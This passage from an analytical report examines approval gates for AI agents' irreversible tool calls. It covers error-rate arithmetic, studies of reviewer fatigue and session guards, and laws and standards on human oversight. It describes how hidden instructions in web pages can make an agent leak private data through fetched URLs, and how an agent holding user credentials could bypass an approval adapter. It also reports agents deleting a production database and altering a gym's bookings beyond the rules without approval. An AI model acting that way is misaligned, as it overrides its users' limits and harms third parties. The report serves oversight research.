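- questions = *N* [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*];
- warranted share = *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*].

The table changes one error rate at a time.

| Miss rate | False-flag rate | Irreversible calls that run unreviewed | Questions | Warranted share |
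|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 20 | 670 | 27% |
| 5% | 5% | 10 | 680 | 28% |
| 20% | 5% | 40 | 650 | 25% |
| 10% | 1% | 20 | 278 | 65% |
| 10% | 10% | 20 | 1,160 | 16% |

Halving the miss rate halves the number of unreviewed irreversible calls but barely changes the user's workload. Halving the false-flag rate reduces the workload much more, because reversible calls outnumber irreversible ones by 49 to 1, but it doesn't reduce the number of unreviewed irreversible calls. Developers who want the software to ask fewer questions therefore benefit most from labeling harmless tools correctly.

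The results also depend on the share of calls that are irreversible. In an estimate published by Anthropic, its model Claude classified 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls sampled from the company's public API as irreversible (for example, sending an e-mail to a customer). At that rate, 10,000 calls would include 80 irreversible ones. With the original error rates, eight of those would run unreviewed, and the user would answer 568 questions, of which 72 (13%) would be warranted.

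False flags could inflate the 0.8% figure. It corresponds to about 8,000 calls, and if Claude wrongly flagged only 0.5% of the reversible calls as irreversible, those errors would make up more than half of the 8,000. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the calls by hand, though they checked the classifications against internal data where they could. Some of the actions may have been simulated. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the sample, and an agent that mainly answers customers' e-mails would have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

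Nobody has measured how often the labels miss real calls that need approval or flag ones that don't. Waghmare and Sufi's comparison gives a rough estimate for tools, assuming their draft registry is correct, though some of its ratings are doubtful. On that assumption, the annotations miss 20 of the 150 tools that need approval (13%) and wrongly flag 41 of the other 331 (12%). Errors in practice may also cluster, since one false label on a popular tool affects every call to it.

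An irreversible call isn't necessarily a mistake, because a user who asks an agent to send an e-mail usually wants it sent. Suppose 10 of the 200 irreversible calls are mistakes, and one of the 10 is wrongly labeled reversible, so the software doesn't ask about it. The other nine are scattered among the 670 questions it does ask, or about one in every 74. If the user catches six and approves three out of habit, four mistakes get through. Better labels could have brought only one of these to the user's attention, because the software had already asked about the other three, which a more careful user could have stopped.

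### Whether people review carefully when asked often

Wang and colleagues argue that frequent questions turn users into "OK-button machines". For example, a request to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts in Claude Code, each interrupting the developer's work. Their argument is plausible, but they ran no user study. They also state that people click through more than 90% of browser warnings about insecure connections, but the paper they cite for this is a study of how analysts in security operations centres view alarms.

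A 2013 field study by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt provides better evidence on browser warnings, covering more than 25 million of them. Users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only 33% of Firefox's. The gap suggests that a warning's design, as well as its frequency, affects whether people ignore it. The comparison with agents is loose, since a browser warning interrupts something the user chose to do, while an approval prompt concerns something the agent chose.

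Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

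The data don't show whether either method catches more mistakes. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with automation from the start, so part of the difference may come from who stays. Watching works best when an error is recoverable. The agent at PocketOS deleted a production database with a single call, and a user watching the screen would have had almost no time to react. A person has to decide on an irreversible action before the call, so a user who relies on watching still needs a gate that requires approval for such actions.

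Some developers hope to ask users fewer questions by predicting their answers. Wang and colleagues report that AutoPermissions predicted users' approval decisions with 85.1% accuracy. However, if users approve some requests without reading them, a model that predicts their answers will approve those requests too. None of these studies measured how often people approve harmful agent actions as the number of questions rises, which designers of approval gates most need to know.

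### Metere's four verification levels

Metere proposes to reduce the number of questions by examining each skill once, before the agent loads it. The skill's manifest, a signed description, lists the kinds of action the skill may take and gives one of four verification levels. The level determines what happens when the skill leads to an irreversible call. The "approver" in the table is the person or program the operator has chosen to decide.

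| Level | What it requires | Rule for irreversible calls |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing | The approver decides on every call |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches that its effects stay within the list | Listed calls run automatically, and the approver decides on the rest |
| Tested | The skill has also passed a test in which the log matched the actual changes in every round | As for "declared", but a mismatch between log and changes ends the session |
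| Formal | An analysis tool has proved that the skill stays within its list | As for "tested" |

The runtime logs every call at all four levels. It never raises a skill's level during a session, and any change to a skill cancels its verification. Metere calls the formal level aspirational. The paper is inconsistent about unlisted calls, which go to the approver in the part on approval but are denied by the gate in the part on capabilities.

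The "declared" level is hard to reconcile with Metere's main argument that a signature shows only that someone endorsed a skill and is no evidence of how it behaves. One of the paper's guidelines forbids raising a skill above "unverified" based on a signature and a clearance check. Yet a declared skill can make irreversible calls without human approval because a signer has examined it.

The runtime can check only the signature, the stated level and whether the signer has the explicit authority needed to vouch at that level. It cannot check how long the signer spent examining the code. Metere could reply that the waiver rests on the examination and not on the signature, but the gate treats "declared" as a verified property when the signer has only attested to it.

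Even a careful examination can leave the user unprotected, because the levels concern whether a skill keeps to its list, not whether particular files should be deleted. Suppose `tidy_folder` is a skill, and the signer notices that it permanently deletes large files. The signer accurately lists permanent deletion on the project drive, so the runtime approves such deletions automatically and the recordings disappear without anyone asking the user. The skill could also pass at "tested", because the log would list three deletions, matching the three missing files. If the signer had missed the deletions and left them off the list, the gate would have stopped them, provided that they went through the runtime.

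Metere makes the best case for accepting the "declared" level, arguing that operators who must approve every irreversible call will soon approve everything, and that a signer's careful examination is better than a tired operator's approval. The paper doesn't measure this effect, and the number of questions may be manageable. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible, as Anthropic estimates, perfect labels would produce 80 questions in 10,000 calls. Metere's definition of "irreversible" would probably produce more, since it includes deletions from any remote store that the runtime doesn't control. An operator who accepts the argument about fatigue could still require the "tested" level before waiving approval, and always require approval for actions with severe consequences.

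### A gate that considers the session so far

An approval gate can also base its decision on the agent's earlier actions. Waghmare and Sufi tested such a gate, called a session guard, on 2,158 recorded runs from the benchmarks AgentDojo and τ²-bench. Once the agent has read data in a session, the guard treats any call that could send data out as irreversible, unless every destination is on an approved list, which was empty in the test.

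Attacks had succeeded in 47 of the runs. The researchers could link 29 of these successes to a particular action, and they left the other 18 out of the comparison. The table shows how many of the 29 actions each gate would have asked about, and how many questions it would have asked in 1,209 runs without an attack.

| Gate asks about | Harmful actions covered, of 29 | Questions in harmless runs |
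|---|---|---|
| High-severity actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
| All writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Actions chosen by the session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, with web pages treated as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The session guard covers 11 more harmful actions than asking about all writes does, and it asks nine more questions. The whole gain depends on how the researchers classify web reading, as the last row shows. Fetching a page sends its address to an outside server, and an attacker's hidden instructions can make the agent include private data in that address. A tool that fetches pages can be accurately labeled read-only, so Codex's writes mode would run it without asking. A gate would also need `openWorldHint` and a record of what the agent has read to catch this risk.

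*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) reports the same distinction in another replay. Shavit sorted 69 AgentDojo tools by hand into 44 that read the user's own data, one that fetches web pages, and 24 that write or act outside. Exempting the 44 from checks removed many false alarms without letting more attacks reach their harmful step, but also exempting the web tool weakened security. Both replays use AgentDojo, so they are not independent evidence. In Shavit's small live trial with a current agent, no attacks succeeded even without a defence, so the attacks may matter less for newer agents.

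Nobody answered the questions in Waghmare and Sufi's test. The software counted each call at which the gate would have asked, then continued with the recorded run. The 29 out of 29 is therefore the number of chances to prevent harm, and a user who approves by habit might have missed them all. Users would have had many occasions to form that habit, because the session guard would have asked for approval of 22% of all calls in the harmless runs. Only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that completed their task would have finished without a question.

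The results also come from a single agent model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers assigned classes to the benchmarks' 106 tools themselves, so the replay didn't test the labels that real tools carry.

### Tying an approval to what the reviewer saw

Software can apply a reviewer's careful decision to something other than what was reviewed. For example, someone approves a change to a program, the agent edits the code again, and the software merges the newer version. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose a design that prevents this by checking the approval when the action is taken.

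1. When the task starts, the software fixes the version of the approval policy and the set of earlier decisions that count.
2. It collects the evidence for the reviewer, such as the code changes and test results, and stores a snapshot of it.
3. The reviewer approves, edits or rejects the change. The software adds the decision to a permanent record, together with the snapshot and a hash of the approved version.
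4. A separate program, the adapter, checks the record and then carries out the merge. Only the adapter holds the credential for merging.

The adapter acts only if the run passed through the required approval step, the policy is the one fixed at the start, and the hash matches the version about to be merged. If the reviewer edited the change, the record contains hashes of the original, the edit and the result.

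The software may reuse an earlier decision only if the policy version is the same, the relevant evidence matches, and the earlier reviewer still has the necessary authority. It then writes a new record for the current action. Codex's remembered approvals, by contrast, depend only on which tool the agent calls.

The reviewer of a `tidy_folder` call might see a list of 412 files and what will happen to each. If another video passes the age limit before the call runs, the list changes, its hash no longer matches, and the adapter blocks the call. But if the reviewer sees only a folder name and the number 90, the system will uphold an approval given without knowing what would happen to the files. EffectMatch could detect the unexpected deletions in that case, because it compares the actual changes with the approved ones.

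The design fails if the agent can access the credential. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run terminal commands with access to the user's credentials, so an agent could merge the code without using the adapter.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design by reconstructing its records from 271,035 past cases of code review, translation and writing assistance. The replay reproduced the stored hashes wherever the original data had them. In the translation data, the records also let them trace extra disagreement with past decisions to a single rule that skipped human review. These tests show that software can build such records from realistic data. They did not compare the design with a working approval system, so its effect on reviewers' decisions is unknown.

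### What added checking costs

Blocking a bad call doesn't complete the user's task, because the agent still has to find an acceptable way to do it. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured this by comparing two kinds of agent on simulated airline and retail customer service tasks, across 2,970 runs with two small open models. One kind acted immediately, while the other used a model to plan each step, propose an action and judge the proposal. If the judge rejected the proposal, the agent could try again.

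Checking made the agents use 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes), partly because it added a planning step. In most settings, fewer than 5% of runs completed the task without breaking a rule. Among runs with at least one intervention, the most successful combination of model and task finished only 21%, and some retail combinations finished almost none. Interventions probably occur more often on difficult tasks, so the low rate isn't entirely due to blocking.

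The headline safety figure is harder to interpret because the abstract states that checking can intercept up to 94% of actions that break the rules, while the introduction gives the 94% as a share of runs. A judge that intervened at least once in 94% of runs would not necessarily have caught 94% of violations. After three attempts in a turn, the agent's last proposal also went ahead by default, even if the judge still objected. An approval gate for irreversible actions would have to refuse at that point.

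The same small model proposed and judged the actions. A stronger model might recover from a refusal more often, and a person who explains the refusal might help more than an automatic critique. The study is evidence that a gate can stop an agent from finishing its work, but it is a weaker guide to how often this happens in current products.

A gate can save time by checking calls with simple rules first and sending only the flagged ones to a model. Shavit measured a median of 5.7 microseconds for a rule-based check and about 3.6 seconds for a review by a reasoning model. The model cleared 22% to 25% of the harmless calls that the rules had flagged and none of the flagged harmful ones. In the invented example, clearing a quarter of the false flags would spare the user about 120 of the 490 needless questions. The 20 irreversible calls that the labels missed would still run, because they would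 never reach the model.

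## What laws, standards and company rules require

The developers of today's approval gates mostly choose for themselves which actions need a person's approval. Three public documents could influence that choice. The European Union's AI Act is law, and the other two are voluntary: the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), and the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six national cyber agencies wrote together.

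| Document | Does human review depend on reversibility? | Who classifies the action? | What evidence must support the class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, it depends on what the system is used for | Nobody; the Act classifies systems, not single actions | None for actions; documents and tests for the system |
| Singapore's framework | Yes, among other things | The organisation that deploys the agent, and in part its users | Not specified |
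| Six agencies' guidance | Yes, together with impact | Designers or operators, never the agent | A risk assessment, with no stated test of recovery |

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants. The same agent could therefore be high-risk when it ranks applicants but normally not when it tidies a project drive, even if it can delete everything on the drive.

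These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reports that the Omnibus, a package of amendments, moved them to 2 December 2027 for the purposes in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output and to stop the system. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A provider could meet this requirement with an approval gate for irreversible actions, but the article doesn't prescribe one. Its only rule about confirming individual results covers remote biometric identification. Two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement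 and border control.

Article 7 of the Act also makes reversibility one factor the European Commission weighs when it considers adding a purpose to Annex III. Under that article, outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible, so an official couldn't call a wrongly refused benefit easily reversible just because the office can pay it later. The Commission's judgement covers a whole type of system, so an approval gate couldn't use it to sort individual tool calls.

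Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. None of these articles requires a copy of the data that an action replaces or deletes, so a provider could comply fully and have a record of a deletion but no copy of the deleted data.

Article 43 determines who checks that a system meets the requirements:

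- For most purposes in Annex III, the provider assesses its own system.
- For biometric systems, the provider may do so only if it has fully applied recognised European standards or specifications. Otherwise an outside body, called a notified body, must assess the system.
- For regulated products, the provider follows the procedure in the product's own law, which often involves a notified body.

The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Providers can also decide that a system with a purpose listed in Annex III is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. European law thus already relies heavily on self-classification, but providers must document their reasons and show them to the authorities on request.

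The EU AI Act has no rules on tool labels. The closest provision, Article 25, requires a supplier of tools for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A provider could use that agreement to demand evidence that a tool's label is accurate. However, the duty does not cover tools released to the public under a free and open-source licence, so the author of a free MCP server would usually be exempt.

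### Singapore's framework

Singapore's government launched its governance framework for AI agents at Davos in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework treats reversibility as one factor in how much damage an agent can do. For example, an agent can easily reschedule a meeting but cannot take back an e-mail to outside parties. Actions that create obligations, such as entering into a contract, may also be hard to reverse.

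The framework recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, for unusual behaviour, and at limits that users set for themselves. Its examples of irreversible actions are permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. The list is simple to apply, but it has no category between reversible and irreversible for a payment that the recipient would refund.

IMDA also recommends testing before deployment whether an agent asks for approval when it should, and auditing the reviewers afterwards. A reviewer who rarely rejects requests, or who answers very quickly, may be approving out of habit. But a reviewer may also reject few requests because the agent proposes good actions. An organisation could check which is happening by including some requests that it knows to be wrong.

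These checks cover the gate and the reviewer, but they would not reveal a misclassified action. If an organisation wrongly classed `tidy_folder` as reversible, an agent that ran it without asking would still pass the test.

A case study in the framework shows how one company, Dayos, assigns classes. Dayos automates business software and uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request by how severe a mistake would be, whether the action can be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

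| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent proposes and the person who made the request confirms |
| 2, partially reversible | 30% | Correcting data mappings, diagnosing failed connections | An engineer approves the agent's fix |
| 3, limited reversibility | 10% | Production deployments, changes to permissions | The agent does not act |

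Access requests are in the first tier and changes to permissions are in the third, although granting access usually means changing a permission. Dayos can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but it can't undo what the person read in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi classify changes to access as hard to recover from. A reviewer examines a sample of first-tier actions every two weeks, so "fully reversible" needs to mean reversible for at least two weeks. The case study doesn't mention testing whether these actions stay reversible that long.

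CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent, explains complex commands in plain language before it asks for approval. In Tencent's example, a command copies a database into a compressed backup file with the day's date in its name, and the explanation calls this "a read-only operation". The command leaves the database unchanged, but it writes a file, and running it again on the same day would overwrite the first backup. The user needs to know which part of the computer the label covers to judge whether it is correct.

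### Guidance from the cyber agencies

The American cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), released joint guidance on 1 May with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance recommends human approval, particularly for actions that "have high impact or are difficult to reverse", such as system resets, sending data out of a network and deleting critical records. It also says a person should review any request to delete logs before it is carried out.

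The guidance is clearest that system designers or operators should decide when approval is necessary, and should not delegate this decision to the agent. By that standard, Dayos partly delegates it. Dayos assigned each type of request to a tier, but the agent judges how urgent and complex each new request is, so a mistake by the agent could put a request on the wrong path.

As evidence, the agencies recommend a risk assessment that classifies actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They also recommend allowing only approved tools and versions and regularly verifying that these are secure, but this check doesn't replace a recovery test. A shorter July notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends approval of "high-impact or sensitive actions", but the recommendation doesn't mention reversibility.

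A classification that considers only the user's losses can miss harm to other people. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), an AI assistant in Australia altered a gym's booking system in August to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and it could not reverse the change. The gym's staff might have been able to restore the place, but the customer who lost it had no part in choosing the agent, its tools or its approval settings.

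### Security standards

In December 2025, OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance, released a list of the top ten risks for agents (OWASP, 2025). According to *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*, a summary by the security vendor Akto, the recommended response to tool misuse is to require additional approval for destructive or high-impact actions and to check permissions independently of the agent's reasoning. In September 2026, OWASP moved "Excessive Agency" to third place in its separate list for language model applications, after comparing experts' rankings with records of real incidents (OWASP, 2026).

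OWASP also took over the *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, which could make such rules easier to enforce. ACS defines points at which an agent platform must let outside software apply a safety policy, so that one policy can work across several platforms. A company could use it to require approval for every irreversible call, but would still need a reliable way to identify those calls.

The American standards institute NIST is at an earlier stage. In February, its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) described plans for voluntary guidelines, open protocols and research on agent identity, but included no rule on reversibility or approval. NIST did request comments on human supervision and escalation, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

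### Company rules and tests of confirmation

Anthropic's documentation for computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate a desktop, advises developers to have a person confirm decisions with meaningful real-world consequences and tasks that need consent, such as financial transactions. Developers judge which decisions qualify. Lawyers have drawn similar rules from the PocketOS deletion. A commentary on Mondaq recommends requiring explicit confirmation before an agent overwrites or deletes production data.

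In January 2025, OpenAI published a system card (a safety report) for Operator, an agent that used a web browser. OpenAI had trained the model to ask the user for confirmation before it completed a purchase, sent an e-mail or took similar steps. In the tests described in the card, which covered 607 tasks involving risky actions, the model asked for confirmation 92% of the time on average.

At that rate, an agent that makes 200 irreversible calls would make 16 of them without asking. OpenAI retired Operator later that year, so the figure doesn't describe current models. In the test, the model itself had to recognise which actions needed confirmation, and the six agencies advise against delegating that decision to the model. OpenAI also decided which tasks counted as risky, so the 92% measures how well the model followed OpenAI's classification. It doesn't measure whether that classification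 was right or how often the model asked unnecessarily.

Public evidence of this kind seems rare. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 research papers and other public documents about agents and recorded which controls each clearly described.

| Control | Documents that clearly described it, of 63 |
|---|---|
| How the agent's tools connect to outside systems | 40 |
| Records of what the agent did | 37 |
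| Where a person or policy can stop an action | 6 |
| Whether the checker is independent of the agent | 4 |
| How to recover from a wrong action | 2 |
| How an affected person can challenge an action | 1 |

Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with a lot of technical detail, so typical documents may describe even less. But a company can have a control without publishing it, so the counts don't show how many systems lack one.

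### Self-declared classes or independent checks

The best argument for letting developers classify their own tools is that outside review would take too long. If a reviewer needed half an hour per tool, the 98,291 tools in Trofimov and Novikov's census would take about 49,000 hours, or 27 years of one person's work, and many tools would need another review after each update. Reviewing only the tools that change something would cut this to about ten years if Stein's estimate of 36% applies. But the reviewer would first have to identify those tools, and the quickest way is to trust the read-only labels, which are part of what the review should check. An operator can avoid relying on those labels for its own tools by blocking writes through permissions.

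Developers also know things that outsiders can't easily discover. Whoever wrote `tidy_folder` knows about the branch that deletes large files, and only the operator of an online service can read its code. Developers can also correct a label faster than an outsider can renew a certificate. When Railway began delaying volume deletions by 48 hours, it could have updated a label the same day, while an outside certificate would have been wrong until someone renewed it.

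The AI Act partly reflects this reasoning. A recital says that providers will generally assess their own Annex III systems because existing certifiers' experience is in product safety. It calls this limit on outside assessment appropriate at least for an initial phase.

Developers have an incentive to give their tools reassuring labels. A tool that interrupts users less is more pleasant to use, and its author rarely has to pay for a user's lost files. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, which gives authors another reason to make their tools sound good. An accurate label can also become false as the software changes, and the ProbeID tests showed that this can happen without a new version number.

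The effect of an action also depends on where the tool runs. The tool's author can't know whether a particular customer keeps backups or who may restore them. This is a reason not to rely on the author alone, but an outside certifier would know just as little about the customer's settings. The organisation that deploys the tool is in the best position to test recovery.

In a workable division of labour, the tool's author would declare the conditions for recovery and the organisation deploying the tool would test them on its own systems. Outside review is most useful when the people at risk have no say in which tool is used, like the customer on the gym's waiting list. An organisation has much less reason to spend money protecting strangers than testing its own backups, because skipping those tests mainly endangers the organisation itself, though its customers may suffer too.

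### What a requirement for verified classes would specify

A rule that "reversible actions may run without approval if their class has been verified" would be too vague to enforce, because an inspector couldn't tell what the organisation had to test. The rule would have to require at least the five entries in the table below, which is filled in for small files in the `tidy_folder` example.

| Entry | What it must state | Example |
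|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The systems and records that the check covers | The project drive and its bin, but not copies on other devices |
| Principal | Whose permissions the recovery uses | The drive's owner, without an administrator's help |
| Recovery path | The exact steps and what counts as success | The bin's restore command returns an identical file to its original folder and overwrites nothing |
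| Time window | How long recovery works | 30 days after the move |
| Re-test date | When the evidence expires | After six months, or on any change to the tool or the bin's settings |

The class would apply only to files up to 1 GB. For larger files, the gate would have to ask a person or block the call, so it would need a list of the affected files before the tool runs.

The rule could tie the minimum time window to the organisation's audits. If audits happen every two weeks and staff have another week to respond, a mistake made just after one audit could take three weeks to correct. The bin's 30-day window would be long enough, but a service that keeps earlier versions for seven days would not qualify.

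The rule should also state how much testing is enough. If the true failure rate of a recovery is *q*, the chance that *n* independent tests all succeed is (1 − *q*)^*n*. To rule out a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, 0.95^*n* must be at most 0.05, which takes 59 tests without a failure. Ruling out a rate of 1% or more takes 299. These numbers hold only if the tests resemble real use.

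Finally, the rule needs a consequence for missing or expired evidence. The simplest is to treat the action as unlabelled, so that the gate requires a person's approval until someone repeats the test.
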